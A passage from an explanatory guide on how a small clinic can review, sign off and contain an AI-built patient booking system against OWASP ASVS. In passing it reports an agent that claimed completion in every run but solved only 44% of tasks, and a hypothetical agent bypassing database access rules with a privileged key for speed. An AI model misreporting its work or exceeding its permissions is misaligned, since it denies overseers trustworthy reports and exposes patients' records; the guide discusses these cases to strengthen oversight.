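| Examine the system and report | Reviewer | 20 | $2,500 |
| Check the repairs | Reviewer | 4 | $500 |
| Run the acceptance tests | Owner and receptionist | 8 | $480 |
| Watch the first two weeks of use | Owner | 5 | $300 |
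| Total | | 42 | $4,080 |

The clinic would still gain $720, because the system is worth $5,000 to it and the agent cost $200.

### What the owner writes and the provider hands over

The owner should write the list of outcomes before the agent starts, or at least before the reviewer does. It needs no technical language.

| Person or program | May | Must never |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor without an account | See which slots are free | See who has taken the others |
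| Patient | Book, move and cancel their own appointments | Learn who the other patients are |
| Receptionist | See names, phone numbers and times, and move any appointment | Open a visit note |
| Clinician | Read and write their patients' notes | Delete a note without leaving a record |
| Coding agent | Change a test copy with invented patients | Open or change live records |

Every entry in the last column gives the reviewer something to try. The owner can also ask the agent what is missing from the list. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that AI models tend to agree with the user and suggests asking neutral questions, so "Who can open a visit note, and how?" is better than "Only clinicians can open the notes, right?"

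The provider should hand over the exact version of the code, the live database rules and settings, the tests and their results, and a list of outside services and libraries. It should also state its assumptions, such as one patient per phone number, and the system's known limits, such as no testing with more than 50 people at once. A clinic on a standard subscription may have nobody at the provider to ask, in which case it would have to export the code from the platform and have the agent write the rest.

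The reviewer should rerun the tests instead of accepting the reported results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every run, but an outside check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them.

### Where the reviewer should spend the time

The clinic needs more than the security test some firms sell, in which the tester attacks a website from outside without seeing its code. According to SoftwareMill, version 5 of ASVS says that such testing is insufficient on its own and that a meaningful check requires internal access. OWASP's *Assessment and Certification*, part of a related standard for software components, recommends an "open book" review, in which the reviewer can see the code, the documentation and the systems that build the software, and can talk to the developers.

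Even with full access, 20 hours is too short to check all of Level 2. If about 90 requirements make up roughly 30% of the standard, it has around 300, and at least 200 apply at Level 2. With three hours set aside for the report, the reviewer would have about five minutes for each. Some won't apply, such as those on video calls, but the reviewer still has to concentrate on the faults that would hurt patients most.

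| Area | What the reviewer does | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Access rules | Reads every database rule, then sends altered requests as a visitor, patient, receptionist and clinician, including to exports and searches | 8 |
| Logins and stored secrets | Checks how the system stores passwords, whether it limits guesses, and whether the pages sent to visitors contain private keys | 4 |
| Backups | Restores one into an empty copy and checks that the system's own account cannot delete it | 2 |
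| Payments | Tries to change a price, or to mark a deposit as paid without paying | 2 |
| Logs | Opens a note and looks for the entry | 1 |
| Report | Describes each fault, how to reproduce it and how to repair it | 3 |

If the clinic takes deposits, a payment company should handle the card numbers so that the booking system never stores them. The system should then check with that company that the money arrived, because a message from the patient's browser can be forged.

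*What's New in ASVS v5* (Yardeni, 2026) gives an example of what a reviewer can find by reading code. A login service was supposed to allow five guesses at a six-digit code. When 50 guesses arrived together, it accepted 47, because it could check the count for several guesses before raising it for any of them. An owner who typed wrong codes one at a time would have seen the limit work. A first repair stopped the automatic tool from reporting the fault, and the test passed. But the service still checked the count and raised it in separate steps, so simultaneous guesses could still exceed the limit. The reviewer needs the four hours for checking repairs partly because of cases like this.

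Yardeni suggests sorting each remaining risk into "owned", meaning the software deals with it, or "accepted", meaning the business knowingly lives with it. For example, the clinic might accept that someone who takes over a patient's email account could reset that patient's password. The owner should be careful about accepting this risk, because the patient bears most of it. A reasonable test is whether the owner would be willing to explain the decision to patients in the waiting room.

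An owner who can't judge a programmer's skill could look for a company that CREST has accredited to test applications against ASVS. OWASP lists CREST's accreditation programme on its ASVS page. An accredited firm might charge more than $3,000, and accreditation doesn't guarantee a careful review.

### The acceptance tests and the sign-off

Once the agent has repaired the faults, the owner and receptionist run the acceptance tests on the repaired version. Using invented patients, they try bookings with known answers, random bookings and everything on the forbidden list. The reviewer should sign only after these tests pass, because otherwise a late repair could change the system after they have signed.

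A sign-off for the clinic might read:

> **Version.** Release 14 of the booking system, code fingerprint 7c1e40b9, with the live database rules and settings as they stood on 18 November 2026.
>
> **Examined.** Every access rule for appointments and visit notes, tested as a visitor, patient, receptionist and clinician. Logins, stored passwords and keys, deposits, the log of opened notes, and the restoring of one backup. I used the Level 2 requirements in chapters 6, 7, 8, 13, 14 and 16 of ASVS 5.0.0.
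>
> **Not examined.** The other chapters, all Level 3 requirements, the hosting company's own systems, the clinic's computers and phones, and compliance with data protection law.
>
> **Findings.** I found three faults. The agent repaired them and I tested the repairs in release 14. One risk remains, which the owner has accepted: a person who controls a patient's email account can reset that patient's password.
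>
> **Lapses.** On 18 November 2027, or as soon as anyone changes the access rules, the logins, the handling of payments, the hosting, or the kinds of data the system holds, or adds a new way to read records.
>
> I carried out this review and accept responsibility for it.
> R. Lindqvist, independent programmer, with phone number and signature

The fingerprint is a short series of letters and digits that a program calculates from the files. Changing a single character in the files changes the fingerprint, so anyone can check whether the live code is the code Lindqvist reviewed. The database settings may not be among those files, so they need their own saved copy.

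The sign-off also has to name the version of ASVS, because the numbering changes between versions. The rule against viewing other people's records was number 4.2.1 in version 4.0.3. In version 5.0.0, access rules moved to chapter 8, and chapter 4 now covers connections between programs. OWASP therefore recommends including the version number when citing a requirement.

The review should list what the reviewer did not check so that the owner can follow up, for example by asking the hosting company for its own security report. OWASP also expects reports to state their scope, especially anything left out. OWASP doesn't certify anyone itself, so an owner should distrust a reviewer who offers an official OWASP certificate.

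The reviewer also has to be able to stop a launch by withholding sign-off. Jarmak distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, where a rejection can be recorded but the launch can still go ahead. If the owner can click "publish" regardless of what Lindqvist concludes, the review is advisory. The platform could instead require a second person's approval to publish, and the clinic could make the reviewer that person.

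### Opening to a few patients first

For the first two weeks, the clinic might invite 20 of its 400 patients to book online while it keeps using its old calendar. The owner would compare the two booking records every evening and stop the trial if anyone saw a record they shouldn't.

A trial with 20 patients limits the harm from a hidden fault only if the system holds no other patients' data. If the clinic copies all its old records across before the trial, an attacker can take all 400 on the first day. The clinic should therefore move the old records last.

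It could also introduce the functions one at a time, starting with bookings, then reminders, then visit notes. Jarmak similarly recommends giving agents more authority one kind of action at a time, and doesn't count success with one kind as evidence about another.

A trial without problems doesn't show that the site is safe from attackers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) warns small businesses that hackers may use AI to find weaknesses quickly, especially in websites, and to target many victims at once. Small businesses therefore have less reason than before to hope that nobody will look for their faults.

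### Which changes need a fresh review

Suppose the owner asks the agent in January for a page where the receptionist can print the day's appointments. The agent writes it with a database key that bypasses the access rules, because that is the quickest way to make the page work. The page prints the right list, but it also sends every visit note for that day to the receptionist's browser without displaying them. The access rules are still as Lindqvist left them, but they don't apply to this page.

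*'Vibe coding' is fun and easy, but there's a major catch* (Azad and Chugh, 2026) describes the same difficulty with repairs, where fixing one problem introduces another elsewhere and the user can't tell what the AI changed. Reviewing everything after every change would be safest, but few clinics could afford it.

| Change | What the clinic should do |
|---|---|
| Opening hours, colors or wording | Run the automatic tests |
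| Security update to a library | Install it promptly and run the automatic tests |
| New report, export, search or reminder | Have the reviewer check who can reach the data through it |
| Repair of a security fault | Have the reviewer check the repair and look for the same fault elsewhere |
| New role or way of logging in | Have the reviewer check all access rules again |
| New hosting company or database | Have the reviewer check access, keys and a restored backup |
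| New kind of data, such as allergies | Sort the system by consequence again, then review it at the new level |

The owner cannot tell whether the agent, when asked to change the wording of a page, also edited the login code. Lindqvist could leave a list of files that nobody may change without a review, and the platform could refuse to publish a release that changes them. The January page would get past this check because it is a new file, so the platform also has to stop any release with new code that reads from the database. Both checks work without the owner understanding the code or relying on the agent's description of what it did.

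The owner can also reduce the cost by grouping small changes into fewer releases. If each partial review takes about four hours and costs $500, reviewing ten changes separately would cost $5,000, while reviewing them in two releases would cost $1,000. In practice, the saving would be smaller because a larger release would take somewhat longer to review.

A sign-off needs an expiry date even if nobody changes the code, because people keep finding faults in the libraries and hosting software it depends on. In *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells organisations to get ready for many more fixes, which it expects will address decades of neglected problems. A one-year expiry is a judgment rather than a researched figure, and a system with more sensitive data or more outside components may need a shorter period.

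### Limiting the damage when a review misses something

Even a good review will miss faults, so the clinic should prepare for them. In March, the NCSC's Dave Chismon wrote that AI-generated code currently poses intolerable risks for many organisations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*, his suggestions include fixed rules that restrict what code can do even after an attacker has taken it over, and hosting that contains the damage from bad code.

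The booking system could limit each account to opening 40 notes an hour, a number a busy clinician would rarely reach. If someone stole a clinician's password and the owner noticed after two hours, the thief would have at most 80 notes instead of all of them. The hosting platform or database has to enforce the limit, because an attacker can bypass the web page.

The coding agent needs limits too. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* notes that many developers let agents act without asking and with all of the developer's permissions. Once the clinic is open, its agent should work only on the test copy and shouldn't have the password to the live database.

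Logs help the clinic respond to a breach, though they can't prevent one. If a complete log shows that a stranger opened 12 patients' notes, the clinic can warn those 12 instead of having to warn all 400. The log should be stored where the booking system can add entries but not delete them, so that an intruder can't erase the evidence.

Backups need a similar separation. Jarmak describes a database incident in which the agent could reach both the main data and the data for recovering it. A warning in the agent's instructions doesn't reduce what the agent can reach. The clinic should keep at least one copy under a different account, with a password that neither the agent nor the booking system has.

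How often the clinic should back up its data depends on how much work it can bear to lose. If it takes 40 bookings in an eight-hour day, it could lose up to 40 with a nightly backup, or about 10 with a backup every two hours. The owner should restore a backup into a test copy every few months and time it. They may find that it takes two days, or that nobody remembers the password.

Somebody also has to be able to switch the system off without asking the agent. Mayer Brown advises companies to decide in advance who may suspend an agent or return to an earlier release. At the clinic, this could be the owner, with the receptionist as deputy and written instructions beside the phone. Returning to an earlier release can bring back faults the agent has since repaired, so the owner or receptionist should go back only to one with a valid sign-off, or take the site offline if there is none. A printed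 list of the next day's appointments would let the clinic keep working.

The clinic's website should also name a person to whom patients and strangers can report problems, because outsiders sometimes find faults, as they did with the open databases at Moltbook and in the Lovable applications.

### When no affordable review is enough

The $3,000 review doesn't reach Level 3, which OWASP recommends for medical records. If each of about 300 requirements took 15 minutes, a full Level 3 review would take 75 hours and cost $9,375, nearly twice what the system is worth to the clinic. The review can also be inadequate if the provider refuses access to the live settings, or if the owner wants the agent to change the system every day, since a sign-off would usually be out of date the same day.

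The best choice for this clinic is probably to keep visit notes out of the booking system, since they cause most of the risk and have little to do with booking appointments. If the clinicians keep the notes in an established medical records product, the booking system needs only names, contact details and appointment times. It can record the length of each appointment instead of the reason for the visit. An intruder could still learn who the patients are, which would be serious at a psychiatric or fertility clinic. But the worst leak would be much less harmful, and a Level 2 review would be easier to justify.

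The owner could also buy the whole booking system. *What you can't vibe code* (2026) argues that AI cannot generate a product's maturity or maintenance, and that these are especially important in data storage, finance and security, where errors are very expensive. Other customers have already found many of the faults in an established product, and its supplier can spread the cost of security work over all of them.

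People often build their own software to avoid a subscription, but maintenance reduces the saving. If each yearly renewal of the sign-off took the reviewer eight hours, at a cost of $1,000, the first renewal would turn the clinic's $720 gain into a loss. Over three years, the agent, the first review, the clinic's own time and two renewals would come to $6,280, or about $174 a month. Hosting and reviews of new features would add to that, so a suitable product for less than $174 a month would be cheaper.

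The NCSC expects AI to make it easier for organisations to build software that is "bespoke enough" instead of subscribing, according to The Record, but warns that the code can be unreliable, insecure and difficult to maintain. A subscription doesn't guarantee security either, so the owner should ask the supplier who last reviewed the product and against which standard. The owner should also ask whether the clinic can export its records if it leaves.

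If the owner wants a dose calculator but cannot pay for clinical testing and finds no approved product that does the job, the clinic should not use one. The owner can still keep the agent's version as a prototype with invented patients, to show a supplier or programmer exactly what the clinic needs.
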